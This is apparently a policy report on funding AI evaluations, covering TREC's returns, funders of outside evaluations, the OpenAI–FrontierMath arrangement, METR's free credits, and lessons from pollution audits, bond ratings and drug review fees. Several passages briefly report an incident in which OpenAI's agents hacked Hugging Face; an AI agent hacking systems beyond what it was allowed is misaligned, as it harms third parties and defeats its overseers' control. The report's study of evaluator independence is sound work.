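The closest precedent for a publicly funded AI test is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 1992 to compare search systems. A TREC test has a collection of documents, a set of queries, and an answer key of judgements about which documents are relevant to each query. The largest collection in common use before TREC had about 12,000 documents, and the first TREC had about 750,000. Each research group had been building its own data, and NIST's *shared data and community evaluations* says individual teams could not afford larger collections.

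Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, blame this shortage on the same market failure, in which researchers could not capture the full benefit of their investment and did not coordinate. They put the investment in TREC between 1991 and 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. At a 7% annual discount rate, they estimate that each dollar of cost brought search researchers $3.35 of benefit, or $5.07 when they extended the survey results to organisations that had not taken part.

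Rowe and colleagues estimated these benefits by asking researchers how much TREC was worth to them. The results rest on 93 respondents in the United States, none of whom had to pay the amount they named. NIST commissioned the study. If the respondents overstated the value by a factor of more than 3.35, the lower estimate would show a net loss.

However, the ratios leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which would have saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. This estimate is even more speculative than the ratios, but it illustrates how much of a test's value can go to people who never hear of it.

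Public funding did not keep TREC up to date, and a publicly funded AI test could fall behind in the same way. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had faded since the early 2000s. Its collections had not kept pace with those of the search companies.

Other measurement programmes appear to have returned even more per dollar than TREC. A NIST summary (2009, later updated) lists 16 studies with an average of $47 in benefits per dollar spent. The results range from 4 for a cholesterol measurement standard to 249 for a computer security project. Five results above 100 pull up the average, and the median is only 8.5. NIST also picked projects that seemed to have helped industry, so even the median is probably too high for a typical programme.

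High returns don't prove that private companies would have failed to do the work. Another NIST report, which reviews 17 such studies, argues that a public programme's results should be compared with what private investment would have achieved. If companies would have built their own TREC five years later, the public programme deserves credit only for providing it five years earlier and for any difference in quality.

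Public funding can also displace private money. Studies of American public radio, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that each dollar from the government reduced private donations by 12 to 19 cents. At that rate, $1 million of public money for AI tests would add $810,000 to $880,000 to total spending. AI companies may behave differently from radio donors, particularly if a free public test lets them cancel one they had planned to pay for.

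### The case against more benchmarks

Some people who work on AI safety believe that more benchmarks would do harm. A benchmark gives developers a clear target, a contest to win and a quick way to check whether a change to a model worked. A rising score also attracts investors. If faster progress is dangerous, the public-goods argument leaves out the harm from these effects. Suppose a test costs $1.5 million and is worth $5 million to its users, but brings forward harms with an expected cost of $4 million. Society would lose $0.5 million by building it, no matter how little of the $5 million its producer captured.

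TREC's history supports the claim that tests speed up progress. NIST reports that participants have doubled the number of useful documents their systems return for a given search, and that most commercial search engines use technology that first appeared at TREC. The benefits in Rowe and colleagues' study are largely cheaper and more effective research, so anyone who wanted search technology to advance slowly would have to count many of them as harms.

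One reply is that AI developers already have private tests, so they would learn little from a public test, while hospitals and regulators would learn a lot. If so, developers can't be free-riding much on one another, and the value that test producers fail to capture must go mainly to buyers, patients and the public. This seems plausible for tests of medical AI, because a developer can measure its model's accuracy privately, while a clinic has few ways to check the developer's claims.

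Evaluators can also reduce the risk through test design, by keeping the items secret and publishing only whether a model passed. This gives developers less to optimise than a detailed score would, but test design can't remove the incentive entirely. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance capabilities, and a test that rewards correct diagnoses will reward more capable models as well as safer ones.

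Critics also doubt that anyone in power would act on an alarming result. They worry that outside testing leaves the public to show that a system is dangerous, when its developer should have to show that it is safe. In their view, the money and talent that go into tests would do more good in campaigns for regulation.

Supporters reply that a law restricting dangerous systems needs some way to identify them, and that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists. The time needed to build a test supports this reply. Six months was not enough for California to prepare a sound bar exam, and regulators who waited for a law to pass before building an AI test could face a similar rush. A law could also require a test without presuming that a system is safe, by barring the developer from releasing a model until it passed. This would leave the burden of proof on the developer, as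 the critics want.

The worry about speeding up AI applies most to benchmarks such as FrontierMath, which reward each gain at the limit of what models can do. It applies much less to studies of patient outcomes. A trial like the one in Kenya gives a developer little to train on, and an inconclusive result gives a clinic a reason to wait before relying on the tool.

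## Who pays now, and whether the payer affects the result

AI developers run most of the evaluations they publish with a new model, and a small group of donors, companies and governments funds much of the outside evaluation. There is little direct evidence that a developer's money has changed a published score. Pollution audits and bond ratings give more reason for concern, because researchers have compared their results under different payment rules.

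### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outside organisations, or just over two per card.

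The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of different developers, and some of them receive money from the developers they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the visible funding. The study found significantly more concentration than there would be if funders chose evaluators at random, though even random choice would produce some concentration in a young field with few funders.

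The study counts evaluations rather than dollars, so a day's work by a developer's own staff counts as much as a trial costing $3 million. Developers' share of the spending could therefore be well above or below 68%. The study also relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it understates developers' role if they pay for outside work without saying so.

Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers also control which evaluators get access to a model and which findings the system card features. An outside evaluation that a developer left out of the card would not be among the 519.

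### How much the main funders spend

Few funders separate evaluations from other work on AI safety. The amounts below cover different periods and activities, so adding them up would not give a total for evaluation.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million (calculated) | June 2022 to October 2026 | Grants to one organisation, Epoch AI |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Safety research, including evaluations |
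| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned budget for all its work |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | The institute's work |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | 2025 tender | Outside technical help with AI safety |

Coefficient Giving, a US foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest private donor. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis that put the foundation's 2024 grants for technical AI safety at $28 million. About two-thirds of that, roughly $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks.

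The UK AI Security Institute has the largest government budget in the table. The technology department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £240 million over the following four years. The planned funding averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is more than twice the estimated cost of exam-grade tests in 20 professional fields. But the institute concentrates on security risks and also funds research other than evaluation, so its budget does little to fill the gap in tests of medical or legal advice.

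The US centre's current spending is harder to establish because the centre is part of NIST. The EU tender covers only part of what the AI Office spends, and donors pay for some of the work done for the Office. Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, a non-profit, to spend six months testing whether AI systems manipulate people. The AI Office needed the results before its new enforcement powers took effect in August. A second grant pays for related evaluations by the research group FAR.AI.

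The AI Safety Fund combines money from the developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with money from philanthropies including Schmidt Sciences and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 projects in December 2025, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was therefore about $455,000, less than a third of the estimated cost of one exam-grade medical test.

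The fund has also lost its independent manager. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four developers that contributed to the fund, now manages it directly.

Governments and developers also sometimes fund the same programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million available through a UK grant scheme for alignment research (research into making AI systems behave as intended), according to AISI, the institute that runs the scheme. OpenAI's contribution is small compared with the institute's budget, but the institute also works with OpenAI on testing its models, so it has an interest in keeping the company's goodwill.

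The same donors fund several evaluators. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, and all three also fund Epoch AI. If one foundation changed its priorities, several evaluators could therefore lose funding at once. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for these assessments "unpredictable and insufficient".

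### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* is an unusually detailed record of one evaluator's income. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts, totaling about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 that makes up 45% of the total.

The page also lists clients and collaborators, but not how much they paid. It shows that one individual gave $200,000 for a benchmark pilot, but not what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving's 96% is therefore a share of the listed donations only, and its share of Epoch AI's total income must be lower.

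OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have worked with Epoch AI on models or benchmarks. In 2026, Epoch AI evaluated Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose core problems OpenAI owns. Epoch AI also advised the EU AI Office, which regulates these companies.

Before accepting a project, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and access to data. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidise AI companies, and any profit supports its public research. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success.

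Coefficient Giving doesn't sell a model, so unlike OpenAI, it has no obvious reason to want a particular company to score well. The foundation could still affect which subjects Epoch AI studies, and Epoch AI would struggle to replace its funding.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for the work. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models' 2%. Epoch AI updated the FrontierMath paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

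The terms of the deal became public only in January 2025, when Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could access all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI was still finishing those 50 problems.

Epoch AI was free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test its own models in-house, while a rival had to rely on Epoch AI.

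Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying. It told some of them, without naming OpenAI, but many never learned of the arrangement. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors who would have access to their work.

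The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to discuss problems over ordinary email. Critics argued that some would have refused to take part if they had known OpenAI would get the answers. Some contributors may have believed they were building a warning system for dangerous abilities, when their work could also help a developer improve its models.

Epoch AI replied that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI was keeping such an agreement, even a written one. An OpenAI employee said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide development of o1 or o3.

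A developer banned from training on a test's questions could still use the test to guide development, by running many experimental versions of a model on it and keeping whichever changes raise the score. One published score for each finished model would be much less useful for this purpose.

No published evidence shows that OpenAI's 25% score was false. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed it was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the unfinished set of 50. When the result came out, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own measurement of its model, on a benchmark that OpenAI owned.

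Without the deal, a benchmark of this size might not exist. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders, and writing the problems probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But OpenAI could have provided the same money under a contract that made its funding public from the start and kept the solutions with Epoch AI.

### METR's free credits

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of advanced AI agents. In 2026 it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running AI models. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the incident.

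METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the EU AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. METR discloses this publicly, and its policy is to name any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

Barnes said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of leading AI companies.

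Free credits are hard to replace because evaluators use so many of them. A theft reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* gives an idea of the scale. Over three weeks, attackers used about $600,000 of credits that an unnamed developer had given to METR. That figure is the commercial value, and supplying the computing probably cost the developer less.

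If METR had refused the credits, its donors would have paid OpenAI $400,000, and the company would have earned revenue from an investigation into its own agents. Free credits are also less tempting than a fee, because METR cannot use them to pay salaries. But an evaluator that builds its methods around free access becomes dependent on it, and a developer could withdraw it after a hostile report.

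A different payer would not solve the problem of which model to use. If the model METR used to examine the evidence shared a weakness with OpenAI's agents, it might overlook the same things. METR could check for this by having people, or another company's model, review a sample of the same records.

Some evaluators take no fee from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. This removes the fee as a source of influence, but AVERI still needs the developer's cooperation to see confidential information.

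### How a payer can influence an evaluation

A payer can choose the topic, see the test items, withhold the results or offer the prospect of more work. Each can occur without the others, and some require no payment.

A payer's influence on the choice of topic is the hardest kind to detect, because every published result can still be accurate. The AI Safety Fund's latest requests for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. None of its 11 new projects tests medical or legal advice given to the public. Those priorities may be sensible for a fund concerned with severe risks, but they leave tests of such advice to other funders. Donors and governments influence topics in the same way, even when they have no product to sell.

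The scope of an investigation can create a similar problem. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main events to 8–13 July but reports that related activity began in May. An investigator who saw only the July records could describe them correctly and still miss how the incident developed. Evaluators therefore need to publish which period they examined and who chose it.

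A developer with access to test items can prepare for the test, as critics feared with FrontierMath. An evaluator can reduce this risk by withholding the solutions, and preferably the questions too. The contract has to allow this, however, since a sponsor that owns the items may be entitled to them.

Some contracts give the AI developer power over what outside assessors publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI released require written approval before publication. They also classify the outputs of unreleased models, and the assessor's work based on those outputs, as confidential.

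Some of this control is reasonable, because a report could reveal how to get around a model's safeguards or describe a product before its launch. But the excerpts state the approval requirement in general terms and do not guarantee that an assessor can publish a finding that is accurate and safe to disclose but embarrassing. OpenAI has approved reports by several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, but readers cannot tell from the published reports how often it asked for changes or refused permission, if it ever did.

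This problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, usually under contracts the public never sees. Several of the paper's authors know these contracts at first hand, but they also work for evaluators that would benefit from stronger auditing rules.

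An evaluator that hopes for repeat business can be cautious even when its current fee is safe. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or credits and promises that payment never depends on the results, but that promise does not cover the next contract. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of winning a $400,000 contract next year, and publishing a harsh report would cut that chance to 60%. Publishing would cost the evaluator $120,000 in expected income (30% of $400,000).

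These future contracts are becoming more valuable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois law also requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". An auditor could therefore depend on the same client year after year.

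Epoch AI has had repeat business from OpenAI. After the first 300 problems, OpenAI commissioned harder ones, and in 2026 the two worked together on an audit of FrontierMath's data. The errors Epoch AI announced that year embarrassed it, but they had also lowered the scores of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had an interest in finding them. Epoch AI's openness about the errors is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a finding that hurt its client.

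A developer may not always want a reassuring result. Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat frightening findings about their models to their own advantage, since a dangerous model is also an impressive one. A payer's influence could therefore raise both capability and safety scores, even though a higher capability score makes the model look more dangerous. Anyone checking for bias has to ask which result would help the payer in that case.

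### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on payment rules comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting factories there must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the usual rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 factories. The 240 factories in the control group kept the usual rules. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

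Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up or adjusted them.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

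The experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays. Auditors in the new system had a different source of income, could not lose a client by reporting a violation, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. If the repeat measurements caused most of the effect, paying auditors from a central pool without repeating their measurements would achieve much less. The same caution applies to proposals to assign AI auditors centrally.

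The Gujarat rules for the control group closely resemble the Illinois law, under which developers hire their own auditors. Both give auditors a similar incentive to make their reports too favorable. The strength of that incentive depends partly on the penalty for failing. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, whereas a poor result on an AI evaluation often has no legal consequence. The pressure on AI auditors could increase as more laws rely on their reports.

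AI evaluators may also have more to lose from a false report than the Gujarat auditors did. METR and Epoch AI publish under their own names for a large audience, while the auditors mostly reported to a regulator and competed for clients in a local market with low prices. Because few AI evaluators are qualified, a developer would also find it harder to replace one that reported bad news. But losing a client would still hurt an evaluator that has only four or five possible clients.

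AI evaluations should be easier to recheck than factory audits in one respect. A second evaluator can rerun a stored version of a model or rescore its saved answers, as Liu did with HAL's logs, while an engineer has to visit the factory and may find that conditions have changed since the audit. But the second evaluator needs access to the model version or the logs, and the developer may keep both confidential.

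The experiment applies most directly to auditors who report whether a company meets a standard. It is weaker evidence about research benchmarks such as FrontierMath, where the sponsor helped create the test. It also cannot be used to estimate how many AI evaluations are misleading, because nobody has repeated a random sample of them.

### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They once made their money mainly by selling ratings to investors. In the 1970s, the main agencies started charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed for corporate bonds in 1974.

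In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P made the switch, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

The increase in S&P's ratings was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker borrower credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest. This makes the increase harder to explain by a general change in how S&P rated bonds. Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds also helps rule out changes in the economy, which would have affected both agencies.

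The study provides good evidence that issuers' money made ratings more generous, though it examines only one historical change at one agency, without random assignment. It does not establish that the higher ratings were less accurate, because S&P could have been too strict before 1974 and become more realistic afterwards. It also does not measure how much investors lost as a result of the more generous ratings.

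S&P had a valuable reputation to protect, so its case is relevant to well-known AI evaluators that rely on their reputations to keep them honest. Although a credit rating involves more judgement than a benchmark with a fixed answer key, AI evaluators still decide how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how to grade unclear answers. The scoring fault in HAL's airline test lowered one agent's score by 13 percentage points, and an evaluator could use such choices to raise a client's score by as much without changing any questions.

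Credit rating agencies that charge the users of their ratings face the copying problem that Arrow described. In the 1970s, agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. A common explanation is that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying.

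## Who should pay

No single payer suits every stage of a validated test. Public money is probably the best way to build one, and a compulsory fee on AI developers is the best way to run it and keep it current. Outcome studies need money from both. Four questions about each payer lead to this split:

- Does the payer have enough money? Exam-grade tests in 20 fields would cost an estimated $31 million to build and $9.8 million a year to maintain. An outcome study in each field would add $60 million to $320 million (20 × $3 million to $16 million).
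- Is the payer independent, or would it gain from a particular result?
- Will the money keep coming for years?
- Does the cost fall on those who benefit from the test or create the risk?

Steady money is important because a neglected test soon loses its value. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test's validity next year is

(1 − δ) × validity this year + A

where δ is the share of validity the test loses each year and A is the validity that new items and repairs add. Suppose a test starts at 100 and loses 40% a year. Adding 40 points a year keeps it at 100. If the money stops after the launch, validity falls to 60 after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. The 40% is invented, but FrontierMath went from almost unsolved to almost saturated in 22 months.

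### Taxpayers

The main argument for public money is that most people who benefit from a published score will never pay for it. Esposito and Zhang call for publicly funded evaluation institutes modelled on NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. These institutes would build and maintain tests in many fields, publish their methods and report regularly. They would also recruit and pay scarce experts, since Esposito and Zhang suspect market rates are below what this work is worth to society.

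Governments can afford the tests, since $31 million comes to only about nine cents per American.

NIST already has a small programme of this type. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary scheme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST warns that the first version has few datasets and tasks, so its results may not predict performance in every real use. It also says that publishing a result is not government approval. A hospital would still need evidence about patients in addition to the programme's independent scores.

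The most serious objection to public funding is political control. A government that pays for a test can cancel it or steer it away from a favoured company's weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have newly limited the independence and expertise of US federal agencies, and it expects partisan influence over them to grow. Esposito and Zhang want the law to insulate the institutes from the companies they evaluate, but that would not protect them from a president. A multi-year contract with an outside non-profit would help somewhat, because interference would be slower and easier to see.

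Governments can also be slow to hire. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that bureaucratic inertia delays the growth of expertise in new fields, and that agencies tend to avoid risk when spending taxpayers' money. One solution is a government-funded laboratory run by an outside organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the US Department of Commerce and argues that it could compete with industry for staff.

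Slow hiring is also less of a problem for professional tests than for security research. The 500-item medical test needs only three full-time staff and about 5,000 hours of doctors' time, which an institute could buy by the hour.

Public funding is the least fair option, since taxpayers would subsidise a rich industry. A government could reduce the subsidy by paying for the first version of a test and charging developers for its upkeep.

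### Developers who pay their own evaluators

Developers have plenty of money, and their products create the risk. Thurnherr and colleagues write that developers should arguably bear most of the cost of evaluating advanced models, because developers gain the most from them. But they warn against having developers do the evaluations too, because a developer that writes or interprets its own test has a conflict of interest.

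One advantage of developers paying evaluators directly is that they can start without waiting for a new law or institution. Another is that developers can offer things that are hard to buy elsewhere, such as access to an unreleased model. OpenAI's free credits for METR's investigation were a direct payment in kind.

A rule can make free access for outside evaluators more dependable. According to Fortune (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to provide it. A developer that follows the code would find it harder to withdraw access after a critical report than one that had offered it as a favour.

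Evaluators are less independent when developers pay them directly. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them, and S&P's bond ratings rose after issuers began to pay for them. Evaluators can point to their reputations and their disclosure of funding, but readers can learn from disclosure only that a result may be too favourable, not by how much. Direct payment is also unsteady, because a developer can stop paying at any time.

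### Pooling developers' money

Under a pooled fund, developers pay for evaluations but don't choose the evaluators. A July 2025 proposal in Tech Policy Press would have each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. These companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million.

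Five companies would therefore contribute $50 million to $250 million a year. Even the lower total would pay for exam-grade tests in all 20 fields in the first year and leave $19 million for outcome studies. But the plan is meant to pay for assessments of particular models, so unless its rules set money aside for building tests, all the money could go to running existing tests.

The plan includes protections against influence. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period with one company and have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face penalties. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund's outside manager as a precedent, but that manager has since closed and the industry's own forum now manages the fund. A new fund would need a rule about who replaces its manager.

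Tying contributions to investment would make the fund grow with the industry but shrink in a downturn. A company that halved its investment would halve its payment, even though its existing models stayed in use and still needed testing. The fund could keep a reserve or set a minimum contribution.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse instead. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those that met them and oversee their work. Developers that opted in would pay a fee, which the clearinghouse would use to support the auditors. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not choose a lenient one.

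This design partly answers the objection about political control, because private auditors would do the technical work. But the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and whoever controlled it could influence which auditors got accredited and which got the difficult cases.

The larger weakness of both plans is that developers could refuse to join. A company with something to hide has the most reason to stay out, and others may leave if they think they are paying for a rival's benefit. Voluntary pools can work when members have a shared interest. Tech Policy Press gives the example of more than 20 entrepreneurs who formed an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. But a boiler owner who skipped inspections risked their own building, while much of the harm from a bad AI system falls on other people.

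Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that joining could bring rewards. Fathom, which sponsored California's new law on AI verification, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. These rewards may persuade a developer that sells to hospitals, but they are less likely to persuade one whose users have never heard of the scheme, so a compulsory fee is safer.

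### Drug review fees

The United States has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. In the year to September 2026, a company that submitted a new drug application with clinical data owed the FDA about $4.7 million. Companies also owed an annual fee of about $442,000 for each approved product covered by the programme. The fees bring in more than $1 billion a year. The application fee is due at submission, and the FDA assigns its own reviewers, so a company cannot choose a more lenient one.

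An equivalent fee for AI could be much smaller. If 50 models a year shared the $9.8 million cost of upkeep in 20 fields, the share would be $196,000 per model. Running all 20 tests might add up to $147,000 per model if they were agent tasks with eight attempts each (20 × $7,360). The total of $343,000 is about 7% of the drug application fee.

A flat fee would be a burden for small developers and for university groups that release free models. Drug application fees pose a similar problem, and drug law allows a waiver for a small company's first application. An AI law could exempt developers below a revenue threshold, though larger developers would then pay more.

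Critics argue that the drug fees make the FDA too dependent on the industry. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the agency and the companies have negotiated goals that include the speed of reviews. These goals can give companies influence over how all reviews are done, even if no company influences a particular decision. The AI fee could avoid some of this influence if the law fixed the amount and left developers out of negotiations over what the tests cover.

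Drug review fees also leave a gap that lawmakers should avoid in AI. The fees pay for judging the evidence about a particular drug, but not for validating measures that every company could use, such as bone density. An AI fee that paid only for reviewing models could leave nobody responsible for improving the tests.

### Donors

Donors can act faster than a legislature and pay for work that has no customer. For example, Founders Pledge made a $200,000 grant for manipulation tests, which the EU's AI Office needed within months. Most foundations also don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than developers to want a particular score.

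But donors' money is usually temporary and often comes from few sources, as with Epoch AI's reliance on Coefficient Giving. Some donors are also close to the industry. The Decoder reports that AVERI, the AI auditing non-profit, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who want more accountability. Those employees may be sincere, but many probably own shares in their employers.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on short grants. It covers 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark of African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing. None of the projects documented a lasting set-up that combined its own computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had the team and the mandate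 but no documented computing of its own.

The projects could still do good work. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for its computing and kept control of its benchmark's design, data and publication. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high, and gave the same rating to a South African project that used its university's hardware and volunteers. They rated projects that designed their own tests but depended on others' computing as partially independent at most. This pattern partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Twelve projects are also too few to show how common the pattern is.

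Adan and colleagues call project funding "poorly suited" to independent evaluation. A grant can pay to build a test, but someone has to keep the team together afterwards to test new models and replace old items. Longer grants would help. A donor with about $2.4 million could pay for five years of upkeep on one medical test (5 × $487,500), or build a new test and cover less than two years of its upkeep.

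Leicht raises a political objection to having donors pay for evaluations. Some of the foundations that fund evaluators also fund advocacy groups that want laws to require evaluations. Opponents can then portray the advocates as trying to create business for evaluators with the same funders. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting a California AI safety bill and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill.

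Leicht suggests separating evaluators from advocates more clearly. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with less attachment to a cause, and organisations with no stake in the evaluation industry, such as government institutes and civil society groups, would hire them and direct their work. This would make advocacy for evaluations more credible. However, a for-profit evaluator needs customers, and if most of them are AI developers, evaluators would move away from advocates but closer to industry. Leicht's proposal works best when a public body or pooled fund is the customer.

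### Hospitals and other deployers

Organisations that use AI systems, often called deployers, benefit directly from knowing whether the systems work. A deployer such as a hospital also knows its patients and records better than any outside evaluator. Before it buys a system, it usually has no reason to favour one developer, but afterwards its managers may be reluctant to find fault with a product they have paid for.

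Local checks can be cheap but slow. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2022 that they spent 115 person-hours, over eight to ten months, auditing two models that predict which patients may be nearing the end of life. At an assumed $150 an hour, the work would cost about $17,000.

Many hospitals repeat this type of work. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those, about 960 hospitals, had checked a model's accuracy on their own data. If each had spent what the Stanford audit would cost, the total would be $16.6 million, enough to build ten exam-grade medical tests.

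Checking a chatbot's advice probably costs more, because someone has to read it. The review of AI-assisted consultations in Kenya would cost about $110,000 at American pay rates. If 960 hospitals each did a similar review, they would spend about $106 million in total.

Only some of this work is needlessly duplicated. Hospitals could share one test of whether a model knows the right dose of a drug, because the answer is much the same in Boston and Chicago. But each hospital must check for itself whether the model can read its records and whether its nurses ignore the warnings. If a shared test could replace half of the $106 million in spending, hospitals would save $53 million per round of checks.

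The savings would justify asking hospitals to contribute, but collecting the money would be difficult. A small rural hospital may have nobody to run even a local check, and every hospital would prefer others to pay for the shared test. Hospitals have more influence as customers. A large hospital group could refuse to buy a system without an independent score, and the developer would then have to pay for the evaluation. The Decoder reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, thinks demands from business customers and insurers could lead to audits without a legal mandate.

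### Insurers and the example of crash tests

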